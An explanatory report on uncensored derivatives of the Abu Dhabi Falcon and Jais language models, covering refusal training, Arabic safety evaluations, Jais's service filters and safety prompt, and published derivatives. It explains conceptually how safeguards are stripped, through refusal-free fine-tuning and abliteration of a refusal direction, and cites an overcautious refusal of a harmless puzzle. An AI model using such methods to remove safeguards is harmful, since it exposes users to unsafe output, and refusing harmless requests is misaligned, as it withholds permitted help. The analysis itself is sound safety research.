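# Uncensored versions of the open Falcon and Jais language models

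## What did TII and Inception release, and how much refusal training did it contain?

Falcon and Jais are families of large language models from Abu Dhabi. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre, has published Falcon models since 2023. Inception, a company in the G42 technology group, developed Jais with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and the American chip maker Cerebras. Falcon began with English and a few other European languages and added Arabic later, while Jais has handled both Arabic and English from the start.

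Both families have open weights. A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, learned in training that determine how it responds. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it, and the developer has no technical way to recall the copies. Most people download such models from a site called a model hub, such as Hugging Face or the Ollama library, where the uploader describes the model on a page called a model card. Many users run a quantised copy, which is compressed to fit on cheaper hardware.

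Some people alter open models to remove refusals, in which a model declines a request that its developer trained it to treat as harmful. An uncensored derivative is an altered copy that its maker says refuses little or nothing. How much the alteration changes depends on how much the original refused, which varies considerably between releases of Falcon and Jais.

### Where refusals come from

Developers first train a base model, which learns only to predict the next words in a text. They then train it further on examples of requests and answers to produce a chat model, also called an "instruct" model.

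Sahu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Jais and Jais-chat*, describe the second stage for the first Jais. They kept the same word-prediction objective but scored the model only on the answer, never on the request. If x is the request and y₁, y₂, … are the successive pieces of the answer, training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A model learns to refuse in the same way it learns to write a recipe or a poem. The developer trains it on dangerous requests paired with answers that begin "I'm sorry", which makes such answers more probable after similar requests. The weights contain no separate safety component that can be switched off. Some developers then train the model to favour better answers over worse ones, but this also only changes how probable each answer is.

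**A base model therefore has no trained refusals to remove.** Someone who wants a Falcon that never declines can take the base model and teach it to chat from examples that contain no refusals. Without such training, a base model is a poor assistant. When Sahu and colleagues tested Arabic text generation, models without instruction training struggled to produce meaningful answers to instructions. Even without refusal training, a base model may occasionally produce a refusal if its web text included chatbot conversations, and it may contain less information about topics that the developer filtered out of the training data.

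People make uncensored derivatives in two main ways. One is filtered fine-tuning, which trains a model on example conversations with the refusals and moral comments removed. A base model trained this way never learns to refuse, and a chat model becomes less likely to refuse or moralize. The other, which the community calls abliteration, edits a chat model's weights to suppress refusal without ordinary retraining, so it is only useful on a model that already refuses.

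### The releases

The table lists the main text models of both families. "B" stands for billions of weights.

| Date | Release | Sizes | Languages | Base or chat | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Falcon | 7B, 40B | English, some European languages | Both | Apache 2.0, after a first TII licence |
| August 2023 | Jais | 13B | Arabic, English | Both | Apache 2.0 |
| September 2023 | Falcon 180B | 180B | English, some European languages | Both | Falcon-180B TII License |
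| November 2023 | Jais 30B | 30B | Arabic, English | Both | Apache 2.0 |
| May 2024 | Falcon 2 | 11B | English and ten other European languages | Base | TII Falcon License 2.0 |
| August 2024 | Jais family, including "adapted" models built on Meta's Llama 2 | 0.6B to 70B | Arabic, English | Both | Apache 2.0 |
| December 2024 | Falcon 3 | 1B to 10B | English, French, Spanish, Portuguese | Both | TII Falcon License 2.0 |
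| May 2025 | Falcon-H1 | 0.5B to 34B | 18, including Arabic | Both | Falcon LLM License |
| May 2025 | Falcon-Arabic, built on Falcon 3 | 7B | Arabic | Both announced | Unconfirmed |
| December 2025 | Jais 2 | 8B, 70B | Arabic, English | Chat versions of both sizes | Apache 2.0 |
| January 2026 | Falcon-H1R | 7B | Multilingual base | Chat, for step-by-step reasoning | Falcon LLM License |

TII published base models alongside the chat models for Falcon 7B, 40B and 180B, Falcon 3 and Falcon-H1, so anyone making a derivative could start from weights that TII had never trained to refuse. The same is true of the first Jais, whose developers released the 13B base and chat models together.

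### What the Jais developers trained in

Inception and its partners have described their safety work in some detail, which makes Jais the easier family to assess.

The chat version of the first Jais was trained on 3.8 million Arabic and 5.9 million English pairs of prompt and response, according to Inception's *Jais-13b-chat* model card. For safety, Sahu and colleagues collected about 1,000 Arabic examples on religion and politics. They also added around 6,000 English questions written to provoke harmful output, each with a harmless response, and translated that set into Arabic. These roughly 13,000 examples amount to a little over one for every thousand ordinary ones. The ratio somewhat understates their effect, because the developers applied them in a further round of tuning, and the last material a model is trained on tends to show in its behavior.

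Sahu and colleagues print the model's answers to five prompts before and after the safety round. Before it, the model began a numbered list in reply to a question about laundering money and started writing a program that rated attractiveness by gender and race. Afterwards it apologised and declined all five. The "before" model had already had ordinary chat training, so these examples suggest that teaching a model to follow instructions produces few refusals by itself, and that most of Jais-chat's refusals came from the small safety set. The examples are hand-picked, though, and the paper's safety section gives no refusal rate.

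The weights were also only part of the protection that the public met. On its own website the Jais service ran several checks around the model:

- A keyword filter looked for obscene or explicit terms in the user's message. If it found one, the service sent a stock refusal and never called the model.
- Two classifiers, which are small models trained to sort text, looked for hate speech and offensive language, with the same result. On held-out examples they were right 96.6% and 94.8% of the time respectively.
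- A safety prompt, a block of standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation, told the model to avoid harmful or illegal content and to be wary of users trying to trick it.

The developers released the two models without the filter or the classifiers. Inception did print a version of the safety prompt in the model card as sample code, and advised users to include it to match the tested performance. This version differs slightly from the English prompt that Sahu and colleagues give for the website. For example, it lacks the website prompt's instruction to refuse to write verses from the Quran. People who downloaded Jais-13b-chat therefore got the effect of those 13,000 examples and a recommended prompt that they could leave out.

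*Jais 2*, the current edition of the Jais Team's technical report (2026), describes 116,000 synthetic question-and-answer pairs made for safety training, about nine times the safety material of the first Jais. Some 50,000 pairs cover general risks such as misinformation, malicious use and leaks of private information. The other 66,000 cover what the team calls regional risks, such as governance, repression, historical disputes and religion. The team had a model write challenging or accusatory questions and pair them with safe responses. A further 136,393 examples taught Jais 2 to explain why a sentence is or is not offensive, which has little to do with declining requests.

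Much of the regional material does not teach refusal either. For questions about social inequality, the instructions to the generating model include citing relevant government programmes and explaining the reasons for policy. For territorial disputes, they include fairly representing the country's legal, historical or strategic claims. Refusal is the last item on each published list, a fallback if the model cannot follow the other guidance. People who speak of "censorship" in Jais 2 may therefore mean either its refusal to help with crimes or its cautious, rather official way of talking about Arab politics. A derivative that no longer refused to help with crimes could still talk about Arab politics in that way.

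### What TII trained in

There is less documentation of refusal training for Falcon than for Jais. TII tuned Falcon-40B-Instruct, its best-known early chat model, on Baize, a set of conversations that researchers produced by having ChatGPT talk to itself. Baize is a general chat dataset and was not designed for safety training. Any refusals that Falcon-40B-Instruct learned from it were copied from ChatGPT's refusals in those conversations. The Jais developers also used Baize, translated into Arabic, but added their own safety examples.

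Better figures are available for the newest model. Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Falcon-H1R* as a 7B model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. They trained it on 3.1 million examples, of which 1.74 million were mathematics, 840,000 code and 310,000 science. The remaining 220,000 examples, 7.1% of the total, fall under "Other", which combines safety data with instruction following, general chat and software tool use. Safety data therefore makes up less than 7.1% of the examples, perhaps far less, but they do not break the category down in their account of the training mixture. They include a safety evaluation in an appendix.

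TII also trained Falcon-H1R from the base version of Falcon-H1 7B rather than the chat version, so any refusals trained into Falcon-H1-7B-Instruct did not carry over. Falcon-H1R had to learn to refuse from that small share of data and the reinforcement learning that followed.

### What the tests found

The two Arabic evaluations that include these models report how often their answers were harmful or safe, but not how often they refused. Safe answers include refusals, corrections of false premises, and careful, general replies.

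The older of the two evaluations is out of date, but it is the only one that examined how Jais refused. *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (Ashraf, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 5,799 Arabic questions, of which 2,726 cover general risks and 3,073 cover sensitive topics in the Arab world. They include direct attacks, the same attacks reworded to seem more innocent, and harmless questions that contain sensitive words. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers of five models. It judged answers on most political topics twice, once from a government's standpoint and once from the opposition's.

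Jais-30B-chat gave harmful answers to 17.7% of the general questions. On the regional questions, 58.2% of its answers were harmful when judged from the government's side and 40.3% when judged from the opposition's. It ranked second safest of the five models overall, behind GPT-4o and well ahead of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which gave harmful answers to 32.5% of the general questions. Ashraf and colleagues found that Jais tended to refuse direct attacks outright, which made it somewhat less helpful. Its answers were by far the shortest, averaging 71 Arabic words, compared with 169 across all five models.

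The weights may not account for all of this, because Ashraf and colleagues tested Jais through its official web service to examine the whole system with its defences. If the service still screened messages as Sahu and colleagues had described, some of those short, flat refusals came from a filter before the messages reached the model. The downloadable model has no such filter, and its harmful-answer rate may well have been higher.

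GPT-4o, which judged the answers, was also unreliable. Ashraf and colleagues compared its judgments with a human annotator's on 300 Arabic items. The human labeled 31 answers harmful, and GPT-4o flagged 23 of them (74.2%). It flagged 42 answers in total, so only 54.8% of its flags were correct. If the same error rates applied to Jais, the model's true rate of harmful answers to general questions would be about 13% rather than 17.7%.

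The Jais Team reran this test for Jais 2, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the judge and rewriting the first scoring question for regional topics. The original question asked whether the model refused to answer, so an even-handed reply counted against it. The new wording accepts either a refusal or an unbiased reply that attacks nobody. The team says it made this change after checking answers by hand and finding that many of those marked unsafe were harmless. That is a fair reason, and the poor precision that Ashraf and colleagues themselves reported supports it. However, the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. The 30B chat models of the Jais family are now rated unsafe on about 13% of regional questions from the government's side, compared with 58.2% for Jais-30B-chat in the 2024 test. The different rubric, the different judge and possibly different model weights all contributed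 to that drop, and no one has measured their separate effects.

Here are the Jais Team's results for its own models and for Falcon-H1, as the percentage of answers that GPT-5 judged safe. All questions were in Arabic.

| Chat model | General risks | Regional, government view | Regional, opposition view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais family 6.7B | 75.72 | 78.64 | 91.63 |
| Jais family 13B | 77.04 | 82.71 | 94.93 |
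| Jais family 30B (8k version) | 78.87 | 86.82 | 95.48 |
| Jais family 30B (16k version) | 79.97 | 87.14 | 95.83 |
| Jais adapted 7B | 73.33 | 67.40 | 86.11 |
| Jais adapted 13B | 80.41 | 81.78 | 94.80 |
| Jais adapted 70B | 80.63 | 90.47 | 97.71 |
| Jais 2 8B | 80.78 | 90.24 | 94.96 |
| Jais 2 8B with safety prompt | 84.48 | 93.80 | 98.35 |
| Jais 2 70B | 82.80 | 88.66 | 93.34 |
| Jais 2 70B with safety prompt | 88.00 | 99.13 | 99.77 |
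| Falcon-H1 7B | 81.44 | 84.78 | 92.67 |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 79.86 | 83.78 | 93.63 |

The two families perform about equally on general risks. This is a little surprising, because the Jais Team took its list of risk types for Jais 2 from this test and subdivided the regional types according to the topics the test questions covered. The team generated new questions for training, so this falls short of training on the test, but a model prepared this way ought to do well. Jais 2 70B beats the older adapted 70B model by about two points on general risks and does worse on both regional measures. Either the 116,000 training examples had less effect than one would expect, or the test is too coarse to detect it.

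The regional columns need careful reading because one scoring question for regional disputes is whether, from the government's side, the answer will "confirm the country's narrative and affirm its sovereign rights". A high score there indicates tact towards governments, but it is almost no evidence of whether the model would help someone commit fraud.

Averaged over the three columns, the safety prompt cuts Jais 2 70B's unsafe answers from 11.7% to 4.4%. The Jais Team calls this a reduction of more than two-thirds, but by its own averages it is slightly less. About three-quarters of the improvement comes from the two regional columns. On general risks, unsafe answers fall only from 17.2% to 12.0%. As in 2023, the prompt is not part of the weights, so the row without it better shows how a downloaded copy behaves when its user adds nothing.

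The Jais Team also ran two other Arabic tests, neither of which measures refusal. In AraSafe, a model labels prompts as safe or harmful, and AraTrust is a multiple-choice quiz on topics such as ethics, privacy and law. The ability to identify harmful requests is evidently separate from the ability to decline them. ALLaM 7B, a Saudi model, labelled only 45% of the AraSafe prompts correctly but gave safe answers to 85% of the general questions, a higher share than any Jais or Falcon model achieved without a safety prompt.

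The first edition of the report, *Jais 2* (2025), breaks the unsafe answers down by type of risk. The most relevant type for uncensored derivatives is malicious uses, the part of the general questions that covers illegal acts, unethical advice and disinformation. Ashraf and colleagues wrote 734 questions in this area. GPT-5 marked Jais 2 70B's answers as unsafe on 268 of these questions (37%), Jais 2 8B's on 293 (40%) and Falcon-H1 34B's on 385 (52%).

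These numbers are high for models with their refusals intact, though they may be somewhat inflated. About a third of the questions (243) are deliberately harmless ones that a good model should answer, and the judge may have wrongly flagged some of those answers. Even if it flagged all 243 for Falcon-H1 34B, that would leave 142 unsafe answers to the other 491 questions, or 29%. An unsafe answer is not necessarily useful, and many of the questions ask for things that any search engine would find. The Falcon-H1 figures also come from the developers of a rival model family, who used a test that MBZUAI researchers created.

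Neither evaluation covers Falcon 7B, 40B or 180B, Falcon 3, Falcon-Arabic or Falcon-H1R, and neither gives safety scores for Jais or Falcon in English, the main language of the early Falcon models. The chat models that were tested refused only part of the time. On this test at least, Falcon-H1 34B gave unsafe answers to about half of the questions on malicious use, even without its refusals removed.

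## Which uncensored versions of Falcon exist, and what was changed in them?

At least three developers have published versions of Falcon that they call uncensored or "decensored", seven models in all. In 2023, Eric Hartford trained the Falcon 7B and 40B base models to chat without training them to refuse. The smaller model is Cognitive Computations' *WizardLM-Uncensored-Falcon-7b*. Around December 2024, a pseudonymous uploader edited four Falcon 3 chat models to remove their refusals. The Ollama library carries them together as huihui-ai's *falcon3-abliterated*. Probably in late 2025, another uploader did the same to the 3B model with a different tool. The result, ChiKoi7's *Falcon3-3B-Instruct-Heretic-GGUF*, is the only one of the seven with published refusal counts.

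| Version | Maker | Date | Starting point | Change | Stated results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-Uncensored-Falcon 7B | Cognitive Computations | 2023 | Falcon 7B base model | Chat training without refusals | None |
| WizardLM-Uncensored-Falcon 40B | Cognitive Computations | By 4 July 2023 | Falcon 40B base model | Chat training without refusals | None |
| Falcon 3 abliterated, 1B, 3B, 7B and 10B | huihui-ai | About December 2024 | Falcon 3 chat models | Weights edited to suppress refusals | None |
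| Falcon 3 3B Heretic | ChiKoi7 | Probably late 2025 | Falcon 3 3B chat model | Weights edited to suppress refusals | Refusal counts in four languages |

### Hartford's Falcon models of 2023

Hartford founded the group Cognitive Computations, which now calls itself Quixi AI and lists "unalignment" among its interests. Alignment here means training a model to follow its developers' values, and users notice it most when the model refuses a request.

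The 7B model's card says Cognitive Computations trained the Falcon base model on part of an existing set of instructions and answers, leaving out answers that "contained alignment / moralizing". Hartford made the 40B version in the same way. He started from base models, so he removed nothing from Falcon. TII built Falcon-40B-Instruct on the same base weights as his 40B model, but without his filtering of the examples.

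No published comparison shows how much less Hartford's model refuses than TII's. The difference may be modest, since TII tuned its version on general chat data. The 7B model card has no test results, and its only sample question is about what a falcon is and whether the user can keep one as a pet.

*Uncensored Models*, the essay in which Hartford explains his method, gives an example of what he wanted to filter out. A user asks the model to play a spy and hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of inspirational quotations. The answer in the training data is a refusal on the grounds that espionage is illegal or unethical. The request is only a word puzzle, and a model trained on many such refusals will refuse other harmless requests.

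Hartford's filter also had to remove "biased" answers. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that refusals are fairly easy to spot, but a program has no obvious way to recognise bias, and whoever defines it may substitute their own. Hartford describes removing as many refusals and biased answers as possible, so some may have survived.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, calls this approach "de-aligned" training and distinguishes it from "toxic" training, which adds harmful examples to make a model better at producing harmful content. Hartford's model card describes only removing answers.

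Lin and colleagues also use "uncensored" more broadly than most makers do, applying it to any model without proper content filtering and ethical safeguards. Their count includes the original Mistral 7B, a base model from the French company Mistral. TII's own Falcon base models are also uncensored by that standard. Counting only altered copies that their makers advertise as uncensored gives a much smaller number.

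Two other projects from 2023 are borderline cases. Hartford announced a second series of uncensored models in *Dolphin* and listed Falcon 40B among the models he planned to build on, but a search found no Dolphin version of Falcon. The second project is a fine-tune of the Falcon 180B base model by the developer jondurbin. It was online by 26 October 2023, when Hartford congratulated jondurbin in a post titled *Amazing!* (2023). Its model card doesn't describe it as uncensored, but a listing by the hosting company Featherless, *airoboros l2 70b 2.1*, says that an earlier jondurbin model, built on Meta's Llama 2, included a small set of examples meant to reduce censorship. If the Falcon version included similar examples, it is effectively an uncensored derivative.

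### Hartford's argument for uncensored models

Hartford calls it "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions, and he accepts that alignment gives the companies behind them legal and political protection. But he objects to building alignment into models that people download and run themselves.

One of Hartford's reasons is that many open chat models learned from ChatGPT's answers and so inherited what he describes as the values of American popular culture, with a liberal and progressive bias. He argues that Christians, Muslims, Democrats and Republicans should each be able to have their own model. His complaint fits Falcon fairly well, because any refusals that Falcon-40B-Instruct learned from the ChatGPT conversations in its training data reflected OpenAI's choices more than those of Falcon's developers in Abu Dhabi.

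Hartford's Falcon models do little to solve that problem, though. In his account, the instruction data for such models usually comes from ChatGPT, and removing the refusals leaves ChatGPT's other answers in place, with any assumptions they contain. A Muslim user who wanted a model that reflected Islamic values would still have to train one.

He also defends particular uses, arguing that a novelist may need a murderer to behave like one, that adults may want erotic role-play, and that a curious person may ask how a bomb works without intending to build one. He adds that software on his own computer should answer when he asks, just as his toaster toasts when he wants it to. The Falcon card compares the model to a knife, a gun, a lighter or a car, and says users are responsible for what they do with it and for any of its output they publish.

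The ownership argument is strongest for someone who runs the model alone at home and keeps the output private, and weaker when the output reaches other people. Society regulates who may drive a car or own a gun, partly because holding the user responsible afterwards does not undo the harm.

Hartford's most technical argument is that alignment should be "composable", meaning that people could add the values they want as a separate layer. The layer he has in mind is a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that someone trains while leaving the original weights unchanged. If W is a block of the original model's weights and ΔW is the add-on, the finished model uses

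W′ = W + ΔW

Communities could publish different versions of ΔW for the same W. A school might add one that declines sexual content, and a religious publisher might add one that follows its own teaching.

The first Jais got most of its refusals in a separate round of training after chat training, which shows that adding values later is technically possible. But its developers released the finished model, so users got the safety training whether or not they asked for it.

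Composable alignment is easier when it starts from an unaligned chat model, because the new training does not have to overcome earlier alignment training. Hartford claims that it must start from one, which is too strong, since further training can also change the values of a model that already refuses.

### Does anyone add the safety layer?

The main objection is that most people will never add it. An issue of the AI research newsletter Interconnects discusses another of Hartford's models, whose description warns of harmful output. It predicts that people will deploy such models anyway once they are capable enough.

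Nothing in Hartford's design prevents this. The Falcon card says only that someone can add alignment separately. Hartford's card for a later Dolphin model, built on Alibaba's Qwen2, advises users to add their own alignment layer before offering the model as a service. The advice is sensible, but the model works just as well without that layer.

Hugging Face lists adapters (add-on weights such as LoRAs) on the page of the model they extend. In early 2025, the page for the 7B Falcon version listed one. The listing does not establish that this adapter was a safety layer, and even if it was, the promised range of alignments had not appeared there after more than a year. Users could have kept their own layers private or used a filter outside the model, and the page would not show either.

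Lin and colleagues used seven directories of AI tools to identify 188 web applications and traced 543 models behind them. They confirmed 173 of those models as uncensored and found 52 applications running on them. These applications sold services such as erotic role-play and help with hacking, so their operators had little reason to add safeguards that would block those services. The figures show that people do offer uncensored models to the public, but not how many ordinary businesses took the same models and added safeguards.

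That the separate layer is seldom added is therefore a reasonable guess, not an established fact. Hartford's side should bear somewhat more of the burden of proof, since he offered that layer as the answer to safety concerns.

How much the missing layer matters depends on who needs protection. The essay *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* argues that the usual alignment training is good at preventing accidental harm to everyday users. This partly supports Hartford, because refusals were never going to stop a determined criminal for long. But it also means that when an operator skips the layer, the people who lose most are ordinary users who did not choose an uncensored model and may not know they are talking to one.

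### Falcon 3 with its refusals removed

The Falcon 3 versions are different because TII had trained the originals to refuse. TII reports, in a description that ChiKoi7 repeats, that the 3B chat model's later training used 1.2 million examples covering science, conversation, code, safety and function calling. TII does not say how many concerned safety.

Chat models internally represent the text they process as long lists of numbers, and researchers found that one direction in these numbers is closely tied to refusing requests. Abliteration, as Lin and colleagues describe it, identifies that direction and changes the model so that it can no longer represent it. This takes less computation than filtered fine-tuning because the model isn't retrained.

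On the card for *Falcon3-10B-Instruct-abliterated*, huihui-ai calls the work a "crude, proof-of-concept implementation". The same words appear on its other cards, including the one for *Qwen3-30B-A3B-abliterated*, so they describe the general method and reveal little about how well it worked on Falcon. The Falcon 3 cards also warn that the output may be empty when people run the model through Ollama.

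The Qwen3 card also warns that there are no default safety guarantees, and users must log in and accept conditions before downloading the model. The card for huihui-ai's *Falcon3-7B-Instruct-abliterated* has no safety warning. It lists the languages, names the original model and explains in a few lines how huihui-ai modified it.

None of the four cards gives a date in its text, but TII released Falcon 3 in December 2024, and a compressed copy of the altered 1B model, bartowski's *Falcon3-1B-Instruct-abliterated-GGUF*, existed by late that month. The uploader therefore took at most a few weeks to remove the refusals that TII had trained the model to give.

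Without test results from huihui-ai, the closest evidence is from other models. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tested 20 modified models on unsafe requests, such as those for election disinformation and criminal instructions. The unmodified models complied with 19.2% of these requests on average, and the modified ones with 80.0%. These averages cover several model families and more than one method of modification, so Falcon 3's rates may differ. But they make it likely that an abliterated Falcon 3 complies much more often than the original and still fails to comply some of the time.

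### What the refusal counts show

ChiKoi7 made the later 3B version with Heretic, a tool for abliteration. Its model card, which survives in a copy on a mirror site, is undated. ChiKoi7 used the same version of Heretic for Featherless' *TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat-v1.0-Heretic* (2025), a listing dated 9 December, which suggests a similar date for the Falcon model.

These are the results that ChiKoi7 reports for 100 harmful prompts in each language:

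| Language | Refusals by TII's original | Refusals after the change | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 11 | 0.04 |
| French | 86 | 7 | 0.0652 |
| Spanish | 96 | 14 | 0.0392 |
| Portuguese | 81 | 4 | 0.0523 |

The first column of numbers is the only evidence here of how often a Falcon 3 chat model refuses. It suggests that TII's safety training worked on direct requests, and worked best in English. It also suggests that the test was easy, because a model that refuses every English prompt was probably given blunt requests, without the disguises people use to get around refusals. These numbers do not contradict the Arabic test in which the newer Falcon-H1 34B gave many unsafe answers, because that test included disguised attacks and some harmless questions.

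The fall in refusals after the edit is far too large to be chance, but the smaller differences between languages could be. With 100 prompts, 11 refusals are compatible with a true rate of roughly 6% to 19%, so the results don't show that the edit worked better in French than in English.

KL divergence measures how much the edit changed the model's predictions. If the original gives each possible next piece of text x the probability P(x), and the altered model gives it Q(x), then

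D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The result is zero if the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions diverge. Heretic measures it on harmless prompts, so ChiKoi7's values, all below 0.07, suggest that the edit mostly preserved ordinary behaviour. They do not measure the quality of answers to harmful prompts.

The refusal counts have a similar limitation. ChiKoi7 counted a response as a refusal if it contained one of a set of phrases, such as an apology or a statement that the model cannot help. In the French, Spanish and Portuguese tests, the list includes the words for "illegal" and "dangerous", so an answer that gives full instructions with a warning could count as a refusal. A refusal that used none of the listed phrases would normally count as an answer, and so would gibberish.

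A finer scale would help, such as the seven grades Sokhansanj uses in the preprint of his study. They separate nonsense and technical errors from outright refusals, and refusals from answers that offer a safer alternative. At the top, a vague reply that technically answers the question counts as partial compliance, and a detailed one as full compliance. The altered Falcon may have given only a few vague sentences in reply to some of the 89 English prompts it no longer refused.

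Even a detailed answer may be wrong. Removing refusals adds no knowledge, and Falcon 3 3B is a small model. TII reports that it scored 29.6% on GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, when answering directly, and 26.5% when writing out its reasoning. Guessing would score about 25%. Someone asking the uncensored version for expert help with dangerous chemistry could well get confident but wrong answers. Tasks that need fluent writing more than expertise, such as abusive messages or simple scams, are a more realistic concern for a model of this size, but the refusal counts do not measure them separately.

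ChiKoi7 also tested their own model, and nobody else appears to have repeated the test. The direction of the result is credible because it agrees with Sokhansanj's findings on other models, but the exact numbers are less certain.

### Arabic and the newer Falcon models

None of the seven versions comes from a model that TII designed for Arabic. Microsoft Azure's *tiiuae falcon 40b* lists English, German, Spanish and French as the model's main languages, with limited ability in seven other European languages. Falcon 3 supports the four languages in ChiKoi7's table. The models may have picked up some Arabic from web text, but no one has tested how well they answer harmful requests in Arabic, or whether the edits to Falcon 3 also suppress refusals in that language.

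TII's later models would matter more to Arabic speakers. *Adapting Falcon3-7B Language Model for Arabic* describes how Boussaha, Alyafeai and colleagues turned Falcon 3 7B into Falcon-Arabic. TII's *Falcon H1 1.5B Instruct* belongs to a family of models trained on 18 languages. TII has since added dedicated Arabic models, described in *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026), and a reasoning model, described in *Introducing Falcon H1R 7B*.

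Web searches found no uncensored version of any of these. They did find ordinary compressed copies, such as sgsystems' *Falcon-H1-7B-FORGE-v2* and s3dev-ai's *Falcon-H1R-7B-gguf*, so people outside TII are already adapting the newer models to run on cheaper hardware.

A search of this kind can easily miss models. Lin and colleagues found that many model cards omit basic information and that some uncensored models are not described as uncensored, so they traced relationships between models and training data instead of relying on descriptions.

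Sokhansanj's survey of 8,608 repositories doesn't settle the question either. Falcon is not among the 15 most frequently modified families listed in his preprint, the last of which has 35 modified versions. But the survey used Hugging Face tags to assign families, and huihui-ai's *Falcon3-3B-Instruct-abliterated* is tagged both "falcon3" and "llama" because Falcon 3 uses the same basic design as Meta's Llama models. Some Falcon 3 versions may therefore be among the 4,386 that the survey counted as Llama.

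Falcon 3 shares its design with Llama, so tools written for Llama work on it with little or no adjustment. This may also help explain why altered versions of Falcon 3 appeared so quickly. Falcon-H1 combines the usual design with a different one called Mamba, which could make existing tools harder to apply. Low demand could equally explain why Falcon-H1 has no uncensored versions, and in either case TII has little assurance that none will appear.

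## Are there uncensored versions of Jais?

A few web searches found no uncensored version of Jais. On 4 December 2026, three searches in English for uncensored or abliterated versions of Jais and Jais 2 returned only official releases, re-uploads and quantised copies. A fourth search, for uncensored Arabic models in general, found no uncensored Jais either.

Quantised (compressed) copies are typical of what people outside Inception publish. For example, mradermacher has published compressed copies of the 2.7B chat model (*jais-family-2p7b-chat-i1-GGUF*) and of a 70B base model (*jais adapted 70b i1 GGUF*). Compression is not meant to change what a model refuses.

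An uncensored Jais may still exist that these searches missed. None of them was in Arabic, mentioned the "adapted" Jais models built on Llama 2, or used Hugging Face's own search. Web search indexes also lag by months, which matters most for Jais 2 because Inception only released it in December 2025. Someone could also have altered a copy and kept it private.

### The closest find

The closest model to an uncensored Jais is airev-ai's *Amal-70b*. According to its model card, which is headed "Jais-Inception-70b", the model is a collaboration between Airev and Inception, trained on synthetic Arabic data. Hugging Face user ehartford edited the card. This is presumably Eric Hartford, who made the uncensored Falcon models, though the page does not confirm it.

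The card does not describe the model as uncensored. It lists six benchmark scores for skills such as mathematics and general knowledge, but none for safety. Hartford's apparent involvement is a reason to wonder whether the model refuses less than an official Jais, but not evidence that it does.

The model probably isn't built on Jais weights. Its files include the licence for Meta's Llama 3, but Inception built its adapted Jais models on Llama 2. The dates also suggest this, because the ehartford account made a duplicate, fne's *Jais-70b*, on 6 June, apparently in 2024, about two months before Inception released its own 70B Jais. Few people download either copy. Hugging Face showed 10 downloads in a month for Amal-70b in August 2026 and 8 for the duplicate in April 2025.

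Airev first published Amal-70b as "Jais-70b", and the heading of its card still has the old name. If someone renamed an altered Jais and left the original name off the card, a search for "Jais" would probably not find it.

### How much attention Jais gets

One possible explanation is that too few hobbyists use Jais for anyone to have made an uncensored version. Download counts give a rough idea of how many people use it. The figures below come from two lists, Inception's *Jais-2-Family* and *Jais Former Releases*, and from the pages for *Jais 2* 70B, Inception's *Jais-2-8B-Chat*, its official quantised copy, an earlier mirror of that copy's page and the first Jais chat model. Each figure covers about one month.

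| Official chat model | Spring 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 8B | About 4,320 (15 March) | 13,406 |
| Jais 2 8B, quantised | 374 (March) | 574 |
| Jais 2 70B | 2,009 (7 March), about 5,180 (15 March) | No figure |
| Jais 13B | About 8,150 (May) | 310 |
| Jais 30B, version 1 | 62 (May) | No figure |
| Jais 30B, version 3 | 33 (May) | No figure |

The download counts are noisy. The count for Jais 2 70B more than doubled in eight days. The count for Jais 13B fell by 96% between May and August, but Inception's account changed its name in between, so the two numbers may not be comparable. The counts also don't measure how many people downloaded a model, since an automated system may fetch the same one many times.

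Even so, the audience looks small. In June 2026, Hugging Face listed 64,100 downloads for just one of the uncensored versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. That is nearly five times the August figure for the official Jais 2 8B, the most downloaded model in the table.

Downloads of the quantised copy are perhaps the best indicator of hobbyist interest, because compressed models suit people who run them at home. One of the versions Inception recommends is 4.8 GiB, small enough for an ordinary laptop. Yet the compressed versions together had only one download for every 23 of the full model. Other uploaders may offer their own compressed copies, so this ratio could understate the interest somewhat.

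Download counts also exclude people who use Jais without installing it. The Jais Team offers Jais 2 70B as a chat app on the web, iOS and Android. App users may dislike its refusals too, but they cannot alter the weights because they have no access to them.

Public discussions suggest that removing refusals was not a priority for people who downloaded Jais. The page for the 13B chat model lists 34 open threads, started over about three years. Many concern failed deployments, errors when saving the model, or compressed versions. The thread with the most reactions is about training the chat model on further instructions, so some users did want to alter it. No thread title mentions refusals or censorship, although the messages inside might. Two other Jais models, Inception's *jais-adapted-7b* and *jais-family-13b*, had five likes each and no discussions in early 2025.

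This evidence supports the idea that a small hobbyist audience is part of the explanation. It can't be the full explanation, because one willing person is enough to make an uncensored version. For example, a single uploader made all four abliterated versions of Falcon 3.

### Did the software get in the way?

The first Jais models have their own architecture, or arrangement of calculations performed with the weights. Inception says the 13B chat model needs a custom model class, which is extra code loaded with the weights. Hugging Face also tags the later 13B family model as needing custom code.

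Because of this, a contributor had to write dedicated support for Jais before it could run in llama.cpp, a popular program for running compressed models on ordinary computers. The change, *Add `JAIS` model(s)*, adds about 90 lines to the script that converts models to the program's format. A tool for removing refusals could have a similar problem, because it has to find the relevant weights in a layout its author may not have planned for.

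Jais 2 has another unusual design. According to the Jais Team, parts of its layers are more than twice as wide, relative to the rest of the model, as those of Llama 3, and they use a different mathematical function. The Jais 2 model cards link to a "Jais 2–compatible" version of Transformers, the standard library for loading models. The link goes to the main Transformers project, which suggests that its developers had added support for Jais 2 by March 2026.

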